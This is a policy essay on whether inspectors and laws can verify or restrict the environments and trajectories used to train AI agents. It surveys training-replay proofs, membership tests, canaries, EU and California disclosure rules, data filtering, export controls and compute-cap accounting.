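Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, introduced the idea of a "proof-of-training-data", a procedure by which a developer can convince an inspector that certain data produced a certain model. It works as follows:

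1. Before training, the developer computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of every item of data and derives a random seed from all the hashes. The seed fixes the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character would change the whole order, which makes it very hard to invent a different dataset afterwards that fits the same model.
2. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals, as most developers do anyway. These saved copies are called checkpoints.
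3. The developer gives the inspector the data, the code, the settings and the checkpoints.
4. The inspector runs cheap tests on every segment between two checkpoints. A model briefly remembers data it has just seen better than other data, so each checkpoint should show this effect for the data the developer claims to have used. The inspector also looks for unusually large jumps in the weights.
5. The inspector picks some segments, reruns the training from the checkpoint before each one and compares the resulting weights with the developer's.

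For the comparison in the last step, let W₀ be the checkpoint at the start of the segment, W₁ the developer's checkpoint at the end and Ŵ the inspector's own result. The error is

‖Ŵ − W₁‖ ÷ ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖)

or the distance between the two results as a share of how far the weights moved. It has to stay below an agreed tolerance rather than equal zero, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them. Badash, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, note that such differences can accumulate over a run and produce different final weights. *SciCheck* (2026) adds that two honest runs from different starting weights end in different, equally valid models. An inspector therefore can't check a run by training a fresh model and comparing the two, but can check a few steps from a known starting point.

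Choi and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, with 124 million weights, and on published checkpoints of models with up to a billion weights. The low-compute tests used 1% of the data and about 1.3% as much computation as training, not counting reruns. They detected transcripts that joined two different runs, contained invented checkpoints or skipped data.

These methods were much weaker against undeclared data, which is mainly what inspectors would need to catch to enforce a rule on environments. The memory test can't find data that the inspector doesn't know about. Rerunning a segment revealed the addition of 5% of code from GitHub, but only if the inspector chose the right segment. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would escape detection.

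The odds are easy to calculate. If the inspector replays each update with probability p, and the developer cheated in k updates, the chance of replaying at least one of them is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An inspector who replays 1% of a run's updates (p = 1%) would have a 95% chance of catching a developer who cheated in 300 of them. But agent training data can be small. At the batch size of the GPT-2 experiment, about 490,000 tokens, one pass through the *LIMI* trajectories would take only seven updates. The inspector would then have about a 7% chance of catching the cheating, and would have to replay more than a third of the run to raise that to 95%. Fine-tuning normally uses smaller batches and several passes, which would mean more updates and improve the inspector's chances.

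Later work has made replay more precise and extended it to larger models. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record a fingerprint of the weights at every update and replay a random 1% of the updates. They tested this on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. It made training the largest model at most 19% slower when the model was split across two chips, the kind of set-up that suits the method best. They detected undeclared data almost every time when there was enough of it to corrupt a model, according to earlier research. The system can also show that a run did not use a particular item. In practice, it relies on a sealed program that runs beside the training, and it assumes the developer can't tamper with that program.

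Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Each checkpoint had to hold the weights, the optimiser's running averages, the state of the random number generator and the position in the data. They also tried focusing the checks on steps where the developer's logs looked odd. On a smaller model, this cut audit time by 49% and 67% for two kinds of cheating with the learning rate, but raised it by 38% for skipped updates, which left little trace in the logs. A developer who knew how the steps were chosen could also smooth the logs to avoid the checks.

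The inspector doesn't need the developer's exact hardware if the developer plans for replay on other machines. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model trained so that anyone can replay any training step on a single ordinary machine and get identical numbers.

All these methods require the developer to show its data to somebody. A zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could avoid that. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove each update used the data the developer had committed to. The system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also proves that the run respected quotas for different kinds of data, and a regulator could set such a quota for agent trajectories. But these proofs are slow to produce. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes up to a second per update for a model with only 10 million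 weights.

If the developer hands over its data, an inspector can easily find a known task in it. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) breaks a test question into 50-character passages and labels the question "dirty" if at least 80% of the passages appear in the training text, though this search would miss a reworded question.

### Replaying an agent's practice

Choi and colleagues warn that their protocol doesn't apply to RL. The protocol derives the seed from the training data, and in RL the model produces that data as it learns. A developer could instead derive the seed from the tasks and environment files, since most of these exist before training starts, but not from exercises that a program generates during training.

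An inspector who wants to replay one RL update for the faulty date library has more to check than in supervised fine-tuning, starting with whether the model practised on the declared tasks. *INTELLECT-2* used a formula based on the machine's address and the step number to assign each contributor's tasks. A checker could repeat the calculation, so contributors couldn't pick easy tasks.

The inspector also has to check that the declared version of the model wrote the trajectory, which can be done without having the model attempt the task again. *TOPLOC* (2025), the method Jaghouar and colleagues used, stores a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's internal calculations for every 32 tokens, or about 0.8 megabytes for a 100,000-token trajectory. The inspector runs the finished text through the same model and compares the fingerprints. This can be up to 100 times faster than generating the text,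 because the model can process all the tokens at once. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) uses a similar check.

*TOPLOC* accepts small numerical differences between chips, and a cheating developer could exploit that margin. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, MIRI, 2026) shows that the margin is often unnecessary. If the developer records the hardware, the software and the number of requests the chip handled together, a checker can usually reproduce the model's calculations exactly. The exceptions were some models with compressed weights, whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order.

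Neither method checks the environment's replies. For the date library, the inspector can start the same container, run the agent's commands and see whether the same tests fail. That won't work if the environment uses a live website or another outside service, whose response may have changed. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) deals with this by storing the original response and supplying it again during the replay. But the replay shows only that the rest of the record is consistent with the stored response, not that the service ever gave it.

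Digital signatures could fill this gap for hosted environments. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove that if an outside source signs each of its answers, a checker who can't see the confidential data can still verify any computation that depends on that source. They also prove that no method can do this for all such computations without some extra assumption. They don't discuss RL, but the vendor of a hosted environment could sign each observation and reward in the same way.

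An inspector would also need to check the reward, because a false reward teaches the model something different from what an inspector would expect from the record. Jaghouar and colleagues checked only that rewards fell within a permitted range, so a contributor could in principle have reported a 1 for a failed attempt. An inspector could rerun the unit tests for the date library, but would need the verifier's code, which a vendor may want to keep secret. If another language model grades the attempts, the inspector needs that model too.

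Once the inspector has confirmed the trajectories and rewards, replaying the update is much like replaying supervised fine-tuning. So every part of an RL run that uses self-contained environments looks checkable in principle. But nobody seems to have verified a whole run of this kind for a multi-step agent. *INTELLECT-2* trained on mathematics and short programming problems, and its checks protected an honest developer from dishonest contributors. A regulator would instead face a developer who may be dishonest and who controls every machine.

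### Testing the finished model

A membership test uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a particular item was in its training data. Researchers usually report the test's accuracy as an AUC, the probability that it gives a random training item a higher score than a random item the model wasn't trained on. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

How well training data can be detected depends heavily on the kind of training. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) reports an AUC of only 0.606 on a hard set of pre-training texts, but 0.984 for models distilled from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The test trains the suspect model to reconstruct a text and measures how well it does, so the tester needs the weights. It hasn't been shown to work for agent trajectories, though these resemble reasoning traces in that a student model learns to reproduce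 them word for word. A company like Anthropic could try such a test on several of the laboratories it accuses without their help, because it has logs of what its own models wrote and those laboratories publish their weights.

RL is harder to detect because the model never copies a fixed answer. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, compare the finished model with the version from just before RL. Both versions attempt a task four to eight times, and the test measures how much the success rate rose and how far the wording shifted. On models with 3 and 7 billion weights trained on mathematics, the AUC was between 0.71 and 0.84. When the threshold allowed one false alarm per 1,000 unused tasks, the test caught 7 to 15% of the tasks the model had trained on.

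That is too weak to prove much about a single task, but an environment often has hundreds. If the same rates applied to the 500 tasks in the office copy, the test would flag 37 to 77 of them in a model trained on them all, and probably at most one in a model trained on none.

The test would probably do worse in a real inspection. The models went through their training tasks up to 60 times, and early in training the test did little better than guessing. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) cites separate research that also found a stronger signal as RL progressed. Liu and colleagues could calibrate the test on known examples of practised and unpractised tasks, which an inspector might not have. The test also failed almost completely on tasks the model could already do. In a smaller trial on tool use, the AUC was about 0.7.

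Most false alarms came from easy tasks on which the model had improved by practising similar ones. A model trained on one company's copy of Slack might therefore appear to have trained on a rival's. This would make the test useless as evidence in a copyright case, but it matters less to a regulator who wants to forbid a whole kind of training.

The larger obstacle is that the inspector needs the tasks, a working verifier and the earlier version of the model. Inspectors can't test whether a model was trained on an environment if they don't know the environment exists, and they are least likely to know about a laboratory's private environments.

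### Marking the data in advance

The owner of an environment can also hide a canary in its data, which is a unique string of characters. If a model later produces the string, it has almost certainly trained on that data or a copy of it. Canaries were designed for cooperative developers, who can search for the string and remove test questions from their training data. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that they don't work against a developer who wants to cheat. Such a developer can delete the string. There seem to be no published detection rates for canaries in agent training, and a model that never produces the string may still have trained on the data.

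Canaries also work poorly in environments. Supervised fine-tuning and RL normally train a model on what the agent writes, not on the environment's output, so a canary hidden in a file that the agent only reads would leave little trace in the model. A canary that the agent had to type, such as an odd file name, would be more likely to leave a trace, but a developer could notice it and rename the file.

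A watermark is harder to remove than a canary because it spreads a faint statistical pattern across the wording of the whole text. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025), researchers deliberately put watermarked test questions into the training data of models with a billion weights. The evidence of contamination grew stronger the more often the questions appeared. Unlike a canary, the method gives the probability that a model not trained on the marked text would have produced such a result. But it relies on the model learning to predict that text, so it suits trajectories better than environments. A developer could also weaken the watermark by rewording the trajectories.

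### Which claims could an inspector check?

How much an inspector can establish depends on the exact claim:

| Claim | If the developer cooperates | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| This model learned from these trajectories | Yes, by replay | Often, with the weights and the trajectories |
| This model practised in this environment | Probably, by replay | Sometimes, with the tasks, the verifier and the model before and after RL |
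| This training run used no undeclared environment | Only if cheating would affect many updates | No |
| The developer uses this environment only for testing | Only for the runs it discloses | No |
| The developer has no copy of this environment | No | No |

The evidence for the more hopeful answers comes from models with at most 32 billion weights, and most had far fewer. Frontier developers could make replay easier by recording the necessary details from the start, but an inspector couldn't reconstruct them afterwards.

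Even with better replay, a developer who cooperates with inspectors could document one model honestly and secretly train another on a forbidden environment. The inspector can check that the model on sale matches the last checkpoint in the record, but that check won't reveal a second model kept for internal use. To find that model, the inspector would have to account for the time of every chip the developer could use, and agent training can take as few as eight servers for a day or two.

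## Which rules on making, selling and disclosing training data could reach environments?

Inspectors are unlikely to find an environment that a developer hides. Rules could instead apply earlier, when someone makes, sells or publishes an environment, or require developers to disclose what they use. Existing laws and proposals of this kind deal with training data in general, and some fit environments much better than others.

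### The case for governing data

Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric AI Governance*, argue that regulators pay too much attention to model size and compute. UniLSeg, a model with 170 million weights, outlines objects in photographs more accurately than PaliGemma, which has 3 billion (81.7 against 73.4 on a common test). UniLSeg specializes in this task and PaliGemma is a generalist, so the result isn't surprising, but a rule based on size would still pick out the less accurate model. The paper also cites a small version of Llama 2 that answered questions better than GPT-3.5 after fine-tuning on well-chosen material.

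Controlling data would let a regulator act before a developer has used any compute. Gupta and colleagues add that much of the necessary law already exists, for example on child sexual abuse material, personal information and classified documents. A model is very unlikely to reveal someone's social security number if the number was never in its training data.

Their premise holds for agents too, since one small model scored very differently depending on which environment it was trained in. But the laws they want to reuse cover material that is illegal or secret in itself. A faulty date library is neither illegal nor secret, even when an agent practises on it.

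Hausenloy and colleagues worry more about catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. They accept that data is easy to copy and hard to withhold, but propose five duties they think would work anyway. They would begin with marker strings, then introduce dataset reporting and customer checks, and add mandatory filtering and security rules only if necessary.

### Five proposed duties

**Marker strings.** The owner of dangerous data would hide a canary string in it and register the string with a regulator, who would share it privately with developers. Developers would have to search their training data for registered strings and remove whatever contained them. Adding a string would cost an environment vendor almost nothing, but customers would then have to remove the environment from their training data, and vendors sell environments for training. Marker strings therefore suit environments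 that nobody should train on, such as those reserved for safety tests. Like any canary, they would only work if developers cooperated.

**Filtering.** Laboratories would have to screen their training data automatically, using criteria from a government safety agency, and auditors would check that the filters worked. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that screening with language models can be expensive at scale and suggest smaller, specialised models. Cost matters less for environments, because 500 task descriptions and their verifiers are much smaller than a pre-training dataset. The harder problem is that RL produces most of its text during training, so a filter would have to judge each task in advance from its instruction and verifier, or judge the rollouts as they appeared. In both cases, the agency would first have to explain what makes a task harmful.

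A reporting rule would require vendors, and developers above a spending threshold, to disclose their pre-training and post-training datasets to a government auditor. Through a secure platform, they would report each dataset's size, sources, composition, filtering methods and significant changes. The rule would suit environments well, since a laboratory could also report the number of distinct tasks in each one. The government would need experts to interpret the reports. It would also have to keep the reports secure, because a collection of every leading laboratory's training plans would be a valuable target for theft.

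The threshold would exempt small companies, but also the training that a compute cap misses. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, two days on the eight servers (64 chips) that Ivison and colleagues used would cost about $9,200, far below any plausible threshold for frontier training.

A security rule would require vendors and laboratories to guard their datasets, and the programs that generate synthetic data, as carefully as they guard model weights, with access controls, encryption, secure computers and regular audits. The theft from Mercor suggests that vendors need such a rule. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a lesser case, a leaked document listing which websites Surge AI's workers could use when preparing training material for Claude. A competitor would learn little from that list, but more from an expert's draft tasks and grading criteria.

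Anthropic can afford such precautions more easily than a vendor with nine employees. The duty would not affect environments that are already public or stop customers from collecting trajectories from a model's ordinary answers. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap for pre-training data, which attackers can sometimes extract by questioning a model, and say they know of few if any accepted defences.

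**Customer checks** would require data vendors to verify their customers' identities, keep records of sales and report the buyers to the government, much as banks check customers to prevent money laundering. The regulator would set the thresholds, based on the amount or type of data. Of the five duties, a government would learn the most about the commercial market from this one. Halluminate has only a small group of customers, so checking them would take little work. A government should also know what Chinese laboratories buy from American vendors before it decides whether to ban the trade, and sales records would replace anonymous sources and press estimates as evidence of those purchases.

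A threshold based on price or subject matter would work better than one based on quantity, because just 78 trajectories can be valuable and a single task can cost $20,000. Buyers could still use front companies to hide their identities, as chip smugglers allegedly have. Like vendor licences, the checks would miss environments that nobody buys.

The most serious problem for the whole approach is that developers can generate their own data. Hausenloy and colleagues recognise that their plan relies on data passing from producers to developers, and that a developer can avoid this supply chain by generating data secretly. At the time, they did not consider synthetic data a viable replacement for human data. That view is out of date for coding agents, because software can now produce usable bug-fixing environments for a few cents a task. Thakur and Hausenloy (2025) warn in *Opportunities and Challenges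 of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data* that synthetic data may also undermine compute governance.

Regulating models would also partly limit the training data they can generate, because a model that lacks some ability shouldn't be able to write data that teaches that ability. But as Hausenloy and colleagues point out, this only works if the regulation covers every capable model. It doesn't cover open-weight models that can already fix bugs, and anyone can use them to produce more trajectories.

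### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce it in August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

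The summary must cover every stage of training, including post-training, and every type of data, so agent training is within its scope. But the Commission designed the form mainly for copyright holders and others with rights to protect. The form groups data by source and doesn't mention task environments or verifiers.

The form treats a dataset as a single, pre-packaged collection of data, so an office application with 500 tasks could count as one. If a laboratory bought that product privately and the purchase wasn't public knowledge, the laboratory would only have to describe the contents in general terms, such as "text" and "machine-generated". Tasks that hired experts wrote for the laboratory would probably go under "other sources", which require a short narrative.

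The form requires more disclosure about distillation. A developer that trains directly on another model's outputs must name that model if it is on the market. A laboratory that used false names to obtain Claude's trajectories, trained on them and then released its model in Europe would have to name Claude or file a false summary. The same part of the form covers AI feedback in RL, so a developer probably also has to disclose any language model that grades the trained model's attempts.

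The treatment of ordinary RL is less clear. A model's own rollouts aren't the output of "another AI model", so they would probably count as another source. Unit tests may not count at all, because the model receives only a score and not the tests themselves. The summary could then leave out the part of the environment that determines which behaviour is rewarded.

Developers must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that they used. If a developer used a trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 30 billion tokens. A set of 15,000 trajectories with 100,000 tokens each would hold only 1.5 billion, so the developer could mention it in a general description without naming it.

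The AI Office checks whether a company has filled in the form correctly, not whether it used particular content. The summary is due only when a model goes on the EU market, so an agent that a laboratory uses only internally isn't covered. Companies that modify somebody else's model can also be exempt. The Commission's separate guidelines treat them as providers only if the modification takes more than about a third of the original model's training compute, and agent training usually takes much less.

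### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) has applied since January 2026. It requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to the public in California, or who substantially changes such a system by fine-tuning it, to post a summary of its training data. The law sets no minimum amount of compute and covers smaller developers. The summary must include twelve items, among them the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data.

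The law defines training to include testing and validation, so a developer can't leave an environment out by claiming to use it only for tests. The law doesn't mention RL, but RL would presumably count as fine-tuning.

Other definitions fit environments badly. An office copy might count as one data point, 500 (one per task) or 32,000 (one per rollout). Gupta and colleagues found it unclear what a data point is and left the definition to future work. The law also describes synthetic data as artificial data that shares some statistical characteristics with "seed data". That description fits an imitation of a customer database better than a record of an agent repairing software.

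| Material | EU template | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment from a vendor | Probably, in general terms | Probably, in general terms |
| Tasks by hired experts | Yes, in general terms | Probably, in general terms |
| Another model's trajectories | Yes, with the model's name if it is on the market | Probably, but without the model's name |
| The model's own rollouts in RL | Probably, in general terms | Unclear |
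| Unit tests used as a verifier | Unclear | Unclear |

These are interpretations of the two texts, and a regulator or court could read them differently.

The summaries that California requires have revealed little so far. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup notes that legislators dropped an earlier requirement to describe each dataset and instead required a "high-level summary". OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists, in a few paragraphs, public data, data from partners, material from users, trainers and researchers, and synthetic data, amounting to trillions of tokens. It doesn't show whether OpenAI has ever bought an environment. Anthropic's document is more detailed, but Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) finds that it doesn't identify specific datasets either. According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, the law has no specific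 penalty or enforcement mechanism.

xAI has sued over even these modest demands, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law. He found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win, but he did not rule that the law was constitutional, according to Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator*. The case went to a federal appeals court, where the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) brief defended public access to information about training data.

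A public list of every environment a laboratory trains on would provoke much stronger objections, with some reason, because it would show competitors what the laboratory was teaching its models. Confidential reports to a regulator would avoid most of that harm. The Commission has promised to review its template as technology changes, and could still add a few lines to the public summary on whether a model practised in task environments, on how many distinct tasks and in what kinds of work. But the AI Act requires a summary of training "content", and providers could argue that a verifier isn't content.

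### Filtering dangerous biology

The best evidence for mandatory filtering comes from biology. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text from which they had removed material relevant to biological weapons. They first flagged documents containing terms associated with that material, then used a small language model to select which of those documents to remove. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

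The filtered models knew much less about dangerous biology and did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. When the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on biothreat-related text, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, far more than models with safeguards added after training could. This resistance matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can fine-tune it.

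Filtering didn't stop the models from using dangerous information that someone put in the prompt or that a search tool found. That is a considerable weakness for agents, which can look things up as they work.

Developers of specialised biological models have used a simpler filter. The team behind Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Gene databases record which organism each sequence comes from, so the team could exclude whole categories without judging each sequence.

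Another way to control biological data is to limit who can see it. American health authorities already publish summaries of many human genetic studies but require researchers to apply for access to individual records. Proposals from 2026 would extend this tiered access to data that could help AI models design pathogens. Most biological data would remain open, and only a narrow band, such as measurements of how particular mutations make a dangerous virus spread more easily, would require checks on the user. These measurements come from difficult laboratory work, so a research funder or journal could impose conditions before anyone released them.

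### Why ordinary work is harder to filter

A biologist can recognise a protocol for growing a dangerous virus, and a keyword list can find many such documents, but there is no similar way to identify a task that makes a model more autonomous. To repair the date library, an agent has to find the relevant file, form a theory about the fault, test it and recover from a mistake. It can use the same skills to run a business or break into a network. A filter strict enough to remove every task that teaches these skills would also remove most useful software training.

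Even in biology, a filter can't remove everything a model might work out for itself. Gupta and colleagues call this "derivation", and give the example of a system that designs a toy rocket by combining an introductory physics textbook with a chemistry textbook, neither of which needs to contain the design. Agent training consists largely of practice in this kind of combination, so checking that each task is harmless is a poor way to judge the abilities that result from all of them.

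The filtered biology models withstood 300 million tokens of hostile fine-tuning, while *LIMI* improved a strong model's project work with roughly one-ninetieth as many tokens. The two experiments used different models and measured different things, so the ratio is only suggestive. But if *LIMI* mostly drew out abilities the model already had, whereas the biology attackers had to supply missing knowledge, a filter on agent training data would have to catch nearly all the relevant examples.

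Filtering pre-training data instead would mean removing the programming discussions, manuals and code from which models first learn to plan technical work. Many of the useful narrow systems that a tool-only regime is meant to preserve also need that material. Content filters are therefore a poor way to limit general agency, even if they work well on dangerous biology.

### Could a law list the most dangerous environments?

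A narrower rule could cover only environments that train particular dangerous skills, most obviously offensive hacking and automated AI research. Hausenloy and colleagues discuss licences, background checks and paywalls for dangerous datasets, and a government could apply the same measures to a short list of environments.

The verifier is the best basis for a definition because it determines what the model gets rewarded for. In a typical hacking exercise, the environment contains a computer with a security flaw and a secret string that only an intruder could read. The verifier gives a reward if the agent returns the string. A law could list any environment that rewards gaining access to a system without its owner's permission, or producing a working attack on it. An inspector could apply that test by reading the verifier, without guessing what the model will learn.

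Some cases would still be borderline. Programmers often prove that a reported fault exists by writing a short program that triggers it. If the fault is a security flaw, that program may be most of an attack. An environment for improving software security could therefore contain the listed skill even if it rewards only the repair. Gupta and colleagues also note that a code-writing model might turn a description of a vulnerability into code that exploits it, so a model trained entirely on ordinary programming may already have part of the skill.

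Security companies also use these environments to train systems that find flaws before criminals do, so a ban would hurt both them and safety testers. It would make more sense to let people use listed environments, provided vendors checked their customers, stored the files securely and told a regulator about each sale.

AI research is harder to define. A law could list environments that reward an agent for improving another model's training, for example by making it faster or more accurate. But speeding up matrix multiplication helps weather forecasters as well as AI developers, and repairing a broken training job is similar to repairing any other program that runs on many computers. A broad definition would cover much of ordinary software engineering, while a narrow one would let developers train agents on each component skill in environments labelled as something else.

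A list could therefore reasonably include hacking environments, but the case for including AI research environments is doubtful. Even a good list would only make specialised practice harder to get. General agent training could still improve the same skills indirectly, and the list would do little about a laboratory that built its own environments, unless the laboratory had to report them.

### Export law and published code

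Governments could also use export controls to keep environments from foreign developers, but these controls usually fail once the material is published, as the history of encryption in the United States shows.

In the early 1990s American law treated strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years but never charged him. In 1995 MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, because the controls didn't apply to printed books. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

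The controls were also challenged on free speech grounds. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, sued for the right to publish an encryption method and its source code. In 1999, a panel of appeal judges decided that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules in 2000 before a final ruling. Another appeals court ruled that year that source code is protected speech, though it left room for the government to regulate what code does. The constitutional question is therefore less settled than opponents of controls sometimes claim.

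American export regulations now generally exclude information and software that anyone can obtain without restrictions, and international control lists have a similar exemption. Environments consist of code, text and data, so publishing one would normally exempt it from these controls. Likewise, the worldwide licence rule announced in January 2025 would have covered the weights of the most powerful closed models but not published weights.

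The exemption matters less for commercial environments than it did for encryption. Zimmermann wanted as many people as possible to have his program, but if Mercor published an environment to avoid a licence requirement, its customers could get it for nothing. Export law could therefore cover private sales by American vendors, the subject of Dagher's proposed ban.

A ban on sales also wouldn't need a definition of dangerous content. If the Commerce Department put a Chinese laboratory on its Entity List, an American vendor would generally need a licence to send it unpublished software, whatever tasks the software contained. Customer checks would help vendors apply the rule and officials notice front companies. Hosted environments would need clearer rules, because the customer uses software on the vendor's server and may never receive a copy.

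A rule based on who the customer is avoids having to decide which tasks are dangerous, which is the hardest problem with environments. But a regime against autonomous agents would also have to restrict domestic buyers, who can use the same published environments as everyone else.

### The cost to open research

Universities and small companies rely on free environments because they can't pay hundreds of thousands of dollars for a private one. Many experiments on how environments affect agents used published tasks, and outsiders can check the results only if they can obtain those tasks. A vendor with a dozen buyers can easily check who they are, but a public site would have to identify everyone who downloaded a file, including students repeating an experiment. People who didn't want to give their names could get a copy elsewhere.

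The burden would also fall unevenly, because a frontier laboratory can hire lawyers and build its environments in-house, while an academic group might decide that publishing its work wasn't worth the trouble. Hausenloy and colleagues try to limit this by applying their reporting duty only above a spending threshold. They also partly acknowledge a problem with their proposed filters, which is that models may need training on harmful material to recognise and counter it. Researchers who study how agents cheat, deceive or attack computers similarly have to build environments in which agents can do those things.

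These drawbacks may be acceptable for a short list of hacking environments, where open access gives attackers specific help. They are much harder to justify for bug-fixing tasks, because anyone determined to train an agent could rebuild the tasks from public repositories, while researchers who followed the rules would lose a shared collection for comparing results.

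## Which controls on the training run itself could work alongside a compute cap?

A model learns from an environment only when someone uses compute to have it practise there or to train it on trajectories recorded there. Regulators of training runs can therefore rely on tracking chips, which any regime with a compute cap has to do anyway, while regulators of the files have to deal with how easily they spread. How much this helps depends on how much compute agent training takes and whose compute the law counts.

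### One base model, two ways to make it an agent

Suppose the cap is 10²⁵ FLOP, and two developers start from the same base model, which has 32 billion weights and was trained on 36 trillion tokens of text. These are roughly the published figures for Qwen3-32B, an open model. A common approximation, which also appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), puts the training compute of a large language model at

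C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The base model therefore took about 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which leaves 3.1 × 10²⁴ under the cap.

One developer uses RL on 10,000 tasks. Mechanize estimates that a laboratory will spend $2,400 on compute for each task, which comes to $24 million for all 10,000. If a chip costs $2 an hour, that buys 12 million chip-hours. If each chip performs between 10¹⁴ and 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the RL adds between 4 × 10²⁴ and 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even the lower figure takes the model over the cap.

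The other developer obtains 10,000 trajectories from someone else's stronger model and trains the base model to imitate them. At 30,000 tokens each, the trajectories total 300 million tokens, and training on them once takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That adds less than 0.001% to the base model's total. On the same assumptions about chips, this training takes 40 to 160 chip-hours and costs between $80 and $320.

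The imitator's model probably won't surpass its teacher, but it can still improve a lot, as Qwen3-32B did when it imitated about 15,000 trajectories in the experiment described earlier.

### Where the $2,400 comes from

Mechanize's figure is a forecast from August 2025. The company assumed 64 attempts per task and 500,000 tokens per attempt, priced at the $15 per million tokens that xAI then charged for Grok 4. That comes to $480 per task in one training run. Mechanize also assumed that a laboratory uses each task five times across its research and production runs. The company sells environments, so it benefits if laboratories believe that cheap tasks waste expensive compute.

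The result for the RL developer depends heavily on these assumptions. If only one of the five uses counts towards the finished model, the RL adds between 0.09 and 0.35 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the model exceeds the cap only at the very top of that range.

The price is also a poor guide to how many operations a 32-billion-weight model needs, because it includes any profit xAI makes and Grok 4 is presumably a much larger model. Counting tokens gives a far lower figure. Writing a token takes about two operations per weight and training on it takes about six, so 320 billion tokens would take about 8 × 10²² FLOP. This leaves out the extra work of handling very long transcripts, but even ten times that total would be comfortably under the cap. Without that extra work, the developer would need about 380,000 such tasks to reach the cap.

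A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore stop this developer only if the RL were very inefficient or the law also counted experimental runs. A general cap has to be high enough to allow pre-training, and agent training can fit within the remaining compute.

A compute cap might increase demand for good environments. Mechanize argues that data and compute complement each other, so the more a laboratory spends on running a task, the more it should be willing to pay for the task itself. A laboratory that couldn't buy more compute at any price would have an even stronger reason not to waste what it had on bad tasks.

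### Whose compute counts?

The imitator needs little compute of its own because someone else trained the teacher. A law could count only the developer's own compute, add the compute that generated the trajectories, or also add the compute that trained the teacher. If the teacher uses 100 billion weights for each token and, like the base model, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, generating the trajectories would add 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to the count, and training the teacher would add 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

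| What the law counts | Imitator's total | Under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and imitation training | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| The same, plus writing the trajectories | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| The same, plus training the teacher | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | No |

Counting the compute used to generate the data makes no visible difference to the total. Including discarded attempts would hardly help, because the total would reach the cap only if the teacher made about 50,000 attempts for every trajectory kept. Counting the compute used to train the teacher does change the result, as it would for any teacher of this size trained on more than about 5 trillion tokens.

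But that rule counts the teacher's full 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP against a developer whether they use ten of its trajectories or 10,000. If a thousand companies trained models on the same teacher's trajectories, the law would count the teacher's training compute a thousand times.

The rule would be useless if it assigned each student the teacher's training compute only in proportion to the share of the teacher's output it used, though that sounds fairer. If the teacher had written a quadrillion tokens for all its customers (an invented figure), a student trained on 300 million of them would be assigned less than 10¹⁹ FLOP. Applying the rule only above a minimum number of trajectories would exempt casual users, but training on as few as 78 has greatly improved a strong model on one kind of work.

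### What existing texts count

The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The European Commission's guidelines on how to count training compute aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

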